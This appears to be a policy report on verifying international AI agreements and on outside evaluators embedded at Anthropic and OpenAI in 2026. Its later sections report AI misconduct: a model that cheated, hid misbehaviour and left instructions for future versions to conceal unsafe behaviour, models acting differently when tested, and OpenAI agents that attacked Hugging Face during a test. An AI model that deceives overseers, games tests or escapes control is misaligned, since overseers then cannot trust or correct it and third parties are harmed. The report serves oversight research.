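Power sensors are simpler and less precise. They show how heavily the chips are being used, and chips that draw more power than the declared job needs may also be doing something else. To check the job itself, monitors could repeat random parts of it on separate, trusted chips and compare the results. Good coverage might take one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Inspectors would also need to return to check for tampering.

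The verification layers that rely on people need much less preparation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues think groups this large would struggle to hide a violation, especially if employees met monitors regularly and could speak in private. Interviews might expose inconsistencies even if nobody blew the whistle. Interviewers need to meet employees in person but don't need to enter a data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest holding the interviews in neutral locations and offering whistleblowers asylum.

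The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason for caution about relying on witnesses to reveal violations, since its size stayed secret for years even though it employed tens of thousands of people. An AI violation might need far fewer people and take only months. Baker and colleagues also expect the number of potential witnesses to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Intelligence agencies can work without the host's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a third party can't easily check what an agency tells it, as the inspectors in Iraq discovered.

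Baker and colleagues treat satellites, cameras and searches for hidden data centres only as supplements, because each covers too little or is too easy to evade. Cameras inside a data centre can show whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips, but not what the chips compute. Someone has to install the cameras, and the monitors may have to visit to check the recordings.

### Which methods are ready

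Scher and Thiergart give more weight to inspectors, who can count chips and match their identification numbers against a register. They also rate each method's feasibility as "high" if they know of no major technical obstacle, "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, and "low" if the method is politically intractable or technically very difficult. Their time estimates cover both design and introduction.

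| Method | What it can show | Are people needed at the site? | Rating by Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Construction of large data centres | Only to follow up a suspicion | High, under 1 year |
| Signals that locate chips | A chip's rough location | Only to check for tampering | High, 2–4 years |
| Secure processor sealed in with each chip | What the chip is doing | Yes, to fit it to existing chips | Medium, 2–5 years |
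| Sensors for power or network traffic | How hard chips work and how they communicate | Yes, to install and check them | High, 1–3 years |
| Cameras, fences and gate checks | Chips entering or leaving | Yes, to install and check them | High, under 2 years |
| Inspections to count chips | Whether the declared chips are there | Yes | High, under 1 year |
| Inspectors reading code | Whether a large training run is under way | Usually | Medium, 1–2 years |
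| Staff interviews | What employees know or can't explain | No, but in person | High, under 1 year |

These ratings assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Their report also cites Baker and colleagues' then-unpublished work, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker support than agreement between independent studies would be.

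Still, the ratings suggest that inspectors would matter most at the beginning. Within a year, governments could send people to count chips and interview staff, while devices that might replace some of those visits would take longer. Scher and Thiergart say that greater access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Even a sensor that reports remotely needs someone to install it and someone else to check that it is still attached to the right chip.

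### Inspections last, or first

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency that would develop in five phases, perhaps over decades, and leave inspections until the last. National AI safety institutes would test new models, then learn to share their results and agree on common safeguards. In the fourth phase, the agency would start monitoring by comparing companies' publications with regulations and independent findings, and by trying out remote cryptographic checks. In the fifth, it would try out data-centre inspections to make sure that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features. Countries would have a reason to join because only those that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips.

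Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Starting small might persuade more governments to join, but the sequence he proposes depends on remote checks that work. If Baker and colleagues are right about the security of current chips, the agency he proposes would rely most on remote checks before anyone had good reason to trust them.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would station inspectors where the chips are from the start. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and believe that an AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²²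 and 10²⁴. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would prohibit runs of a size that developers had already completed.

Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. The cap would therefore not restrict small users, but it would make a banned run very slow for anyone with a single unmonitored group of chips.

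Under the draft agreement, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, with fewer inspections as engineers developed tamper-resistant features. Challenge inspections would help to find undeclared chips. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. Such research might not involve a large machine that monitors could inspect, so they would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. The United States and China would lead the governing council and could verify each other's compliance independently. If they did, some monitors would represent a rival state, as the Americans at Votkinsk did.

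The two plans differ partly because an agency that harmonises safety standards can tolerate missing some violations in its early years, while a ban meant to prevent extinction can't. The drawback of the stricter plan is that it would bring inspectors close to a country's most valuable technology before the equipment to protect its secrets was ready. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information, but think the danger from superintelligence is worse.

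### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Belfield argues that the process of making AI is very tangible, in reply to critics of an "IAEA for AI" who object that AI is intangible software. He estimates that the largest training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This gives good reason to think that monitors could keep track of chips, but weaker reason to think that anyone could keep track of the models.

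An inventory can reveal that uranium is missing, but it can't reveal that a model's weights have been copied, because the original stays in place. Running a copy on a small scale also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Baker and colleagues limited their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they concede that smaller uses might be dangerous too. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside the data centre where the host trained them, but the security would have to stop the host's own government from removing a copy.

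Uranium and AI chips both have civilian uses. Uranium's enrichment level gives inspectors a physical clue to its purpose, but a chip looks the same whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Inspectors who suspected a violation could ask the host to switch the chips off, which Scher and Thiergart include as an emergency measure, but this might disrupt hospitals or businesses that had done nothing wrong.

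The computation needed for a given AI ability also falls as algorithms improve, whereas physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs. A computation threshold that seems strict one year may permit dangerous models a few years later. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back any particular ability indefinitely. They think its role is to give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

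An inspector could also give her government a complete AI model by copying its weights, whereas inspectors at Votkinsk could not have taken a missile. A single data centre may serve a company's customers, its researchers and the armed forces, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI chips away from military facilities.

### Three warnings from arms control

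In War on the Rocks, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a more modest hypothetical bargain. Under it, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, but could continue to build better models. Each side would gain some warning of what the other was doing. Daley draws three cautions from arms control about even this limited arrangement.

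His first concern is the familiar trade-off between transparency and security. Records of how many chips a country has and how heavily it uses them can confirm a declaration, but they also show how quickly the country could turn its computing power to military work. His second is that better analysis helps spies as well as monitors. A series of harmless-looking reports, combined with satellite images and hiring records, might reveal a laboratory's schedule, and a future AI system might extract still more from the stored data.

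Daley's third warning is that governments cannot use instruments to determine how much doubt they should accept, as the dispute over whether a test ban needed three or seven inspections showed. Opponents of an agreement can present any imaginable way to evade it as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

He fears that these problems feed one another. A host worried about spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less sure that the host is complying. The rival's politicians then demand closer inspections, which makes the host worry more about spying. In this way, better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach.

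This argument rests on a few historical cases. In the dispute over the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, experts from both countries agreed on a solution within weeks, a better outcome than the argument would predict. But both governments already had a treaty they wanted to keep.

### Narrow measurements and shared equipment

Verification designs usually protect secrets by measuring as little as possible. Scher and Thiergart's most practical example limits the connections between chips. Large training runs normally need thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text can run on a much smaller group. A host could, for example, arrange its chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors would check the cables and networking equipment, and cameras would record any changes, without anyone needing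 to read the host's code.

Scher and Thiergart rate this method as highly feasible and think it would take one to two years. It would hamper some permitted uses, such as generating video, and new ways of training across slow connections could make it useless.

Scher and Thiergart also propose letting inspectors read the code once and record the chips' power use while the host runs approved work. After that, the inspectors would only compare new readings with that record, but they would have to come back whenever the host changed its software substantially. To limit leaks, Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors who live at the site and have little contact with their home country.

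Some tests have to handle secrets, so both sides would need equipment they trusted. Baker and colleagues suggest simple devices with a published design. The host could scan them, take apart a random sample and restrict what they transmit, while the monitors used seals and their own suppliers to guard against tampering by the host.

For larger tests, the monitors would provide and operate a small cluster of computers in an inner room. The host would control the outer room, search people as they left and block every unauthorised signal. The host's models and data could go in, but perhaps only "pass" or "fail" would come out. Scher and Thiergart rate a trusted data centre of this kind as medium and estimate that it would take one to six years. Even CargoScan, the much simpler scanner at Votkinsk, came into use more than a year and a half after the inspectors arrived.

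In the one small trial of a related idea, Britain's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, in which security features on the chips protected confidential information during safety tests. The pilot is evidence that companies can run such tests, but everyone involved was cooperating.

In War on the Rocks, Daley wants hosts to be able to check what monitors have collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". He admits that whether this could work against a hostile state is still conjecture. A host could also never control what the other side's intelligence agencies deduced from other sources. He adds that speed matters as much as secrecy, because monitors who discover a banned training run after the developer has copied the model can report it, but too late for the warning to be useful.

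### The United States and China

The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on frontier AI that inspectors could check. Belfield says China took part in the international AI summits at a high level, but the series also had a smaller track for the United States and its allies. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that politicians in both countries appeared to be backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country. Later that year, Scher and colleagues said the political will for their proposed treaty did not exist.

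The agreement War on the Rocks described in August 2026 was still hypothetical. Daley thought it plausible only if neither country expected a temporary lead to become permanent. A government that expected this would have little reason to warn its rival, however well the monitoring protected its secrets.

Daley suggests that scientists, companies and government agencies start testing verification methods together before negotiators settle into fixed positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did something similar for nuclear tests over two decades, and its methods became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or separately in each country.

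## The first outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026 outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Only a handful of these arrangements exist, each with its own terms, so they can't support statistics. But they show how much access the two companies granted when they had to turn a broad promise into an agreement.

### Testing from outside

Outsiders were testing AI models well before any company let them work on site. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of several abilities, including deceiving people, undermining oversight, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems.

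These evaluators could see how a model behaved, but they depended on the company to tell them how it had been trained. When METR assessed a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about the pressures in the model's training. METR (2026) concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and on incidents that OpenAI had shared. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these problems, since this suggested it would also catch more dangerous ones. That inference is fair if OpenAI shares the worst of what it finds, but METR couldn't easily check this from outside.

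Some companies had already shared more than finished models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and then decided how much of it METR could publish.

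Even with good access to a model, evaluators can't answer some questions. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. If a model does well on a test of whether AI systems resist being switched off, the developer may have trained it to pass that particular test, and an evaluator needs the training data and logs to find out.

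Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Its *Scheming research* lists strategic deception and sabotage among the things it looked for. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI itself disclosed that the model had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who sees only a few saved versions of a model could easily miss something like this.

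### The September pledges

By the time Amodei published his essay on 12 September, he was alarmed that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. He wanted companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and outsiders to confirm that they had.

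Embedded evaluators were the first step of Amodei's plan. In the second, AI companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. In the third, governments would seek similar limits with authoritarian states. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any such commitment. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, and he expected this to go better with permanent evaluators in place.

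Suppose two companies agree to test each new model for two months before letting it write code for its successor. Each would gain by starting early while the other waited, and neither could see what the other was doing internally. An evaluator inside each company could confirm that it had waited without revealing anything else about the model. The evaluators could reassure each company about the other, as peacekeepers did in Fortna's study, but only if they were free to report what they found.

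*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access Amodei promised as permanent. Responding the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same" (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

Other executives were more guarded. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the responsibility on each company, saying it shouldn't release a product unless it was confident the product was safe. Huang's rule wouldn't cover models that a company uses internally but never releases, which were one of Amodei's main worries.

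"Employee-like access" is a loose standard, because employees within a company differ widely in what they can see. A recruiter usually can't read training data, and an engineer on one project may know little about another. But almost any employee can talk to a colleague without asking permission and read at least some internal messages. The main disputes at OpenAI came to be about those two freedoms.

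### Anthropic's two kinds of evaluator

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave (known as red-teaming), assess their alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Anthropic promised the evaluators access comparable to an employee's in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It said this would let them watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff.

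Outside evaluators already did most of the tasks Anthropic listed for Faculty. Only an insider could follow the company's decisions and check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic said access makes this possible, but didn't list it among Faculty's tasks. Anthropic also said it was still working out many of the details, so the announcement is better evidence of what it intended than of what Faculty's staff can do.

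Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic described the money as building capacity for embedded evaluation, and Accenture described it more broadly as investment in AI safety. It isn't a fee for evaluating Anthropic. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly, but says pooled or government money should eventually replace those payments. The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

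Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reported in September that Anthropic was also discussing a trial with METR, which METR would fund itself. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR's team was working at Anthropic by mid-October. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If METR is following that policy at Anthropic, the company pays only one of its two evaluators. If both examined the same safeguard and published separately, their reports could work as a rough version of the back-checks in Gujarat. Outsiders would have a reason to distrust the paid evaluator if it consistently found fewer problems.

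Anthropic also said it would keep training and releasing models while the evaluators worked. The evaluators can therefore observe and advise, but the company hasn't made its next release depend on their approval.

### Three weeks at OpenAI

Evaluators had worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI before the pledges. A red-teamer had spent three weeks inside Anthropic by May, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test how the company monitors its AI agents.

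CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not reveal on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

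The exercise identified several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected the safeguards it actually uses, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and the two researchers had left by then. Checking a fix should be easier than finding the weakness, and an evaluator permanently based at the company could do it within days.

Findings from a short visit also go out of date quickly in a company that changes so fast. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. By the time the public read the summary, its description of the system was three months old.

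### The agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce would assess its models and safeguards. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, would help OpenAI monitor its training runs. The first table compares their tasks and resources with those of the earlier arrangements, and the second compares their rights.

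| Arrangement | Task | Staff and duration | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Test models, alignment and safeguards | A dedicated team; investment planned over five years | Anthropic pays |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Test the monitoring of AI agents | One researcher each for three weeks | METR takes no money from AI companies; Redwood unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Unclear |
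| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | Specialists in model internals; duration unclear | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run; test monitors again | Unclear | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December | No fee; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |

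| Arrangement | Access | Publication | If the company refuses or redacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty | Comparable to an employee's | Unsettled in September | Unsettled in September |
| METR and Redwood | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | A broad summary | Evaluators could not disclose redactions by themselves |
| Apollo | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved employees | Two reports, with possible redactions | Apollo can say how this limits its conclusions |
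| Goodfire | Internal signals from models during training | Mostly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings | Unclear |
| METR, from November | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Its own report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Appeal to executives, then to a board committee; can report refusals |

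Apollo has the most ambitious task, which is to examine four claims quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not tried it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo can't rely on tests alone, because its earlier work with OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Records from training and everyday use can show what a model did when it had less reason to suspect a test.

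OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to enforce because OpenAI decides which reason applies. For example, a record of how OpenAI trained a misbehaving model could be both a trade secret and embarrassing.

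The rules on employees are stricter. Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it (a step called attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can check the records for the test and publish what it finds. If the records are ambiguous, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was in dispute, but perhaps not what it was. This attestation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company review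 testimony against itself, and the engineer may suspect that her managers could identify her.

METR has more freedom to choose its own questions. OpenAI selected the training run for METR to examine, its largest to date using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and decides how to search for problems that OpenAI's tests may have missed. There was only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of the monitors, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that the assessment's scope was still under discussion.

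Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI vets Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, which includes Christmas and New Year, when the people Transluce most needs to question may be away.

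A host's right to vet evaluators can be harmless or very damaging, depending on how the host uses it. Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors without expelling the agency. OpenAI's stated grounds for rejecting evaluators are narrower and quite ordinary for a company protecting valuable secrets. If OpenAI did reject someone for being too critical, Transluce could say so when it publishes its working conditions, as it has committed to do.

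Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an inspector. It will use its own tools to find unwanted behaviour during training, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can fix it. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its valuation in February. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is poorly placed to vouch for an AI company because it hopes to sell to them.

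### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Several AI safety researchers said the November agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked readers to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

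OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company's announcement listed source code, training data, saved versions of models and monitoring systems among the resources it would open.

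OpenAI is right that there are no standards, and Anthropic said the same when it announced its deal with Accenture. But Altman had chosen a standard himself in September. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo calls its pilot a first step towards broader rights. The evaluators have no obvious reason to understate their own access, so their statements show that OpenAI had not yet done what Altman pledged under these two agreements.

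It is less clear whether OpenAI is retreating from the pledge or working towards it. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and noted that OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he suspected a retreat. OpenAI linked the programme to the accord it had signed at the White House and didn't mention Altman's promise. But its terms have improved since the summer, when it admitted two researchers for three weeks and they couldn't disclose redactions by themselves. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and both Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their findings.

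OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have yet to agree on the details, but it may cover how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which would be much closer to checking the company's conduct. If that assessment still excludes internal messages and unapproved employees, it will be hard to keep describing those limits as a cautious start.

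Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is difficult because Apollo and Transluce published their restrictions, which let critics examine OpenAI's terms in detail, whereas Anthropic announced the Accenture deal before settling many of its terms. A company that lets evaluators describe their limits may look worse than one that has said less, and unfortunately this could give other companies a reason to keep their terms private.

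### Could a rival rely on the reports?

The publication terms create a problem for Amodei's plan to make coordination easier. He worries most about companies using unreleased models to build better ones. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI only uses internally, but it can't publish results about any internal-only model. Anthropic's managers could read Transluce's whole public report and still not know whether OpenAI was limiting its use of those models.

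The board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent, will receive Transluce's complete findings. The committee may be able to make OpenAI's managers act on a problem. But it is part of the OpenAI Foundation, so a competitor deciding whether to slow down has little reason to treat the committee's silence as evidence of compliance.

METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run comes closer to what a pacing agreement would need, since an agreement might well limit runs of that kind. But the assessment is meant to find misbehaviour by the model, and a developer could train a well-behaved model faster than the agreement allowed. To check the pace, an evaluator would need to know when the run started, how much computation it used and what the company did with the model afterwards.

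Facts about dates and computation reveal less than a model's code or training methods, so a company might agree to publish them even if it wanted to redact nearly everything else. For coordination, a short statement of these facts from evaluators at each company could be more useful than a long report on one model's behaviour.

### What working inside added

The summer exercise is the best evidence that working inside a company helps. To examine the monitoring system, METR and Redwood needed access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and staff, which evaluators who could only question a model would not have had. OpenAI changed its safeguards because of what they found.

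Much of the benefit may have come from access, and physical presence may have mattered mainly because it made that access acceptable to OpenAI. OpenAI kept the researchers on its premises and its devices in the building so that it could show the researchers more without losing control of its secrets. This eased the trade-off between transparency and security. Secure remote access might work just as well for reading records, if the company trusted it.

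Conversation benefits more directly from being on site. Evaluators don't always know which document to ask for, and a colleague at the next desk may mention a problem that no search would have found. OpenAI's rules remove much of this advantage, because Apollo has to involve the company before an unapproved employee can say anything substantive. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If both companies keep these policies, comparing METR's experience at each could give a useful, though unscientific, indication of how much informal conversation adds.

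TecnoAndroid reports that many in the field, including people at Apollo, believe permanent outside observers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An experienced outsider might have questioned the test's design beforehand. But once the agents had escaped, an observer reading logs would have had to notice in time and persuade someone to stop them. Automatic monitoring seems better suited to that job, with people checking that the monitors work.

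### What the pilots can't show about deterrence

A successful pilot would provide little evidence about whether evaluators deter violations, because if violations are rare, a short pilot would probably have none anyway. Suppose a company breaks one of its safety rules once a year on average, at random times, and evaluators have no effect on it. A six-week pilot would still have no new violations about 89% of the time, and a four-month pilot about 72% of the time.

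An evaluator who finds a violation shows that she can detect such violations, which may discourage later ones. But unless the violation happened before she arrived, her presence failed to prevent it. A rise in reported incidents is also ambiguous, because the company may be behaving worse or more of its incidents may be getting detected. Reported air pollution in China, for example, rose when automatic monitors replaced local officials.

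Apollo can only examine agreed models and periods, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. These limits make displacement possible, since a manager under pressure could move a doubtful experiment to another model or delay it until the evaluators leave. American cities polluted slightly more on days when air monitors were off, and an AI company would find it much easier than a city to reschedule its work. Access to old records reduces this risk, because staff have a reason to behave now if they expect someone to read their logs later.

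The host companies aren't typical either. Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators and had an interest in showing that they work. OpenAI made its pledge two months after its agents attacked another company. By the time it signed the November agreements, California had sued it over that attack and similar incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Either company might have become more careful in 2026 without evaluators.

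A company that wanted better evidence could tell several teams that outsiders might examine their work that quarter. The evaluators would choose some of those teams at random and keep the choice secret until the quarter ended. Their findings would show how often teams break rules when they expect a possible check, and the company could compare these teams with others that had been told no check was coming. The comparison would work for everyday rules about testing and monitoring, which apply to many teams. It would provide little evidence about the decisions that worry Amodei most, because a company makes only a few of those each year and the same few executives make them all.

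## Independence, disclosure and enforcement: proposed rules for evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI largely set the terms on which outside evaluators entered their offices in 2026. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an industry group for evaluators, and signatories of its open letter included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of Transluce and several other evaluation organisations. Some signatories would therefore gain if AI companies hired evaluators on these terms.

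### Independence

The signatories want evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. Accenture fails the second condition because it already partners with Anthropic. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the two companies promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. An Accenture evaluator who found a serious flaw in Claude would be damaging a product her own firm helps sell. Neither company's press release addressed this conflict of interest.

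The test would benefit some of the people who proposed it, since it would rule out many large consulting firms and leave more work to specialist evaluators. But the danger it addresses is real. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books and ignored signs of fraud.

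Under the letter's proposal, a company could still pay its evaluator directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on her findings. The Gujarat trial suggests that this rule is too weak if the company can hire someone else the next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar point to CNBC (2026), asking whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent and nobody has settled how to fund it. Urgency is a fair reason to pay an evaluator directly, but a weaker reason to choose a business partner, especially when METR was prepared to use its own money.

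Koivula and Tlaie would stop companies from choosing their own assessors and paying them directly. Each company would put perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies, into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. A company couldn't cut its contribution to punish a bad report, but it could leave the fund unless a law required it to contribute.

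The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, finance them through industry fees and assign them to companies. This is close to the arrangement that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. But the factories in Gujarat had to have an audit, while the proposed fees would be opt-in, so companies with something to hide might not join.

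Changing who pays wouldn't remove personal ties. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has criticised METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which addresses the funding but not the personal ties. METR has disclosed more in its own reports. NPR found disclosures that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with such staff, and that free use of the companies' models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

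Excluding everyone with such ties might leave few people who could do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that the careers of qualified people will probably have crossed. As a partial solution in medicine, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with ties to a relevant company discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluation team could likewise let a former OpenAI engineer explain OpenAI's systems while others wrote the conclusions.

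### What evaluators may publish

The signatories want evaluators to publish their findings and evidence, with a time limit on the company's redactions. Companies could redact only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Evaluators could also speak to the company's board without managers filtering what they said.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* likewise argues for maximum transparency by default, partly so that others can repeat an evaluation. The usual objection is that full publication would help attackers, since a report explaining exactly how an evaluator got a model to give advice on a biological weapon would show others how to do the same. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian proposal allows for this risk by withholding hazardous weapons data and details of successful attacks on safeguards.

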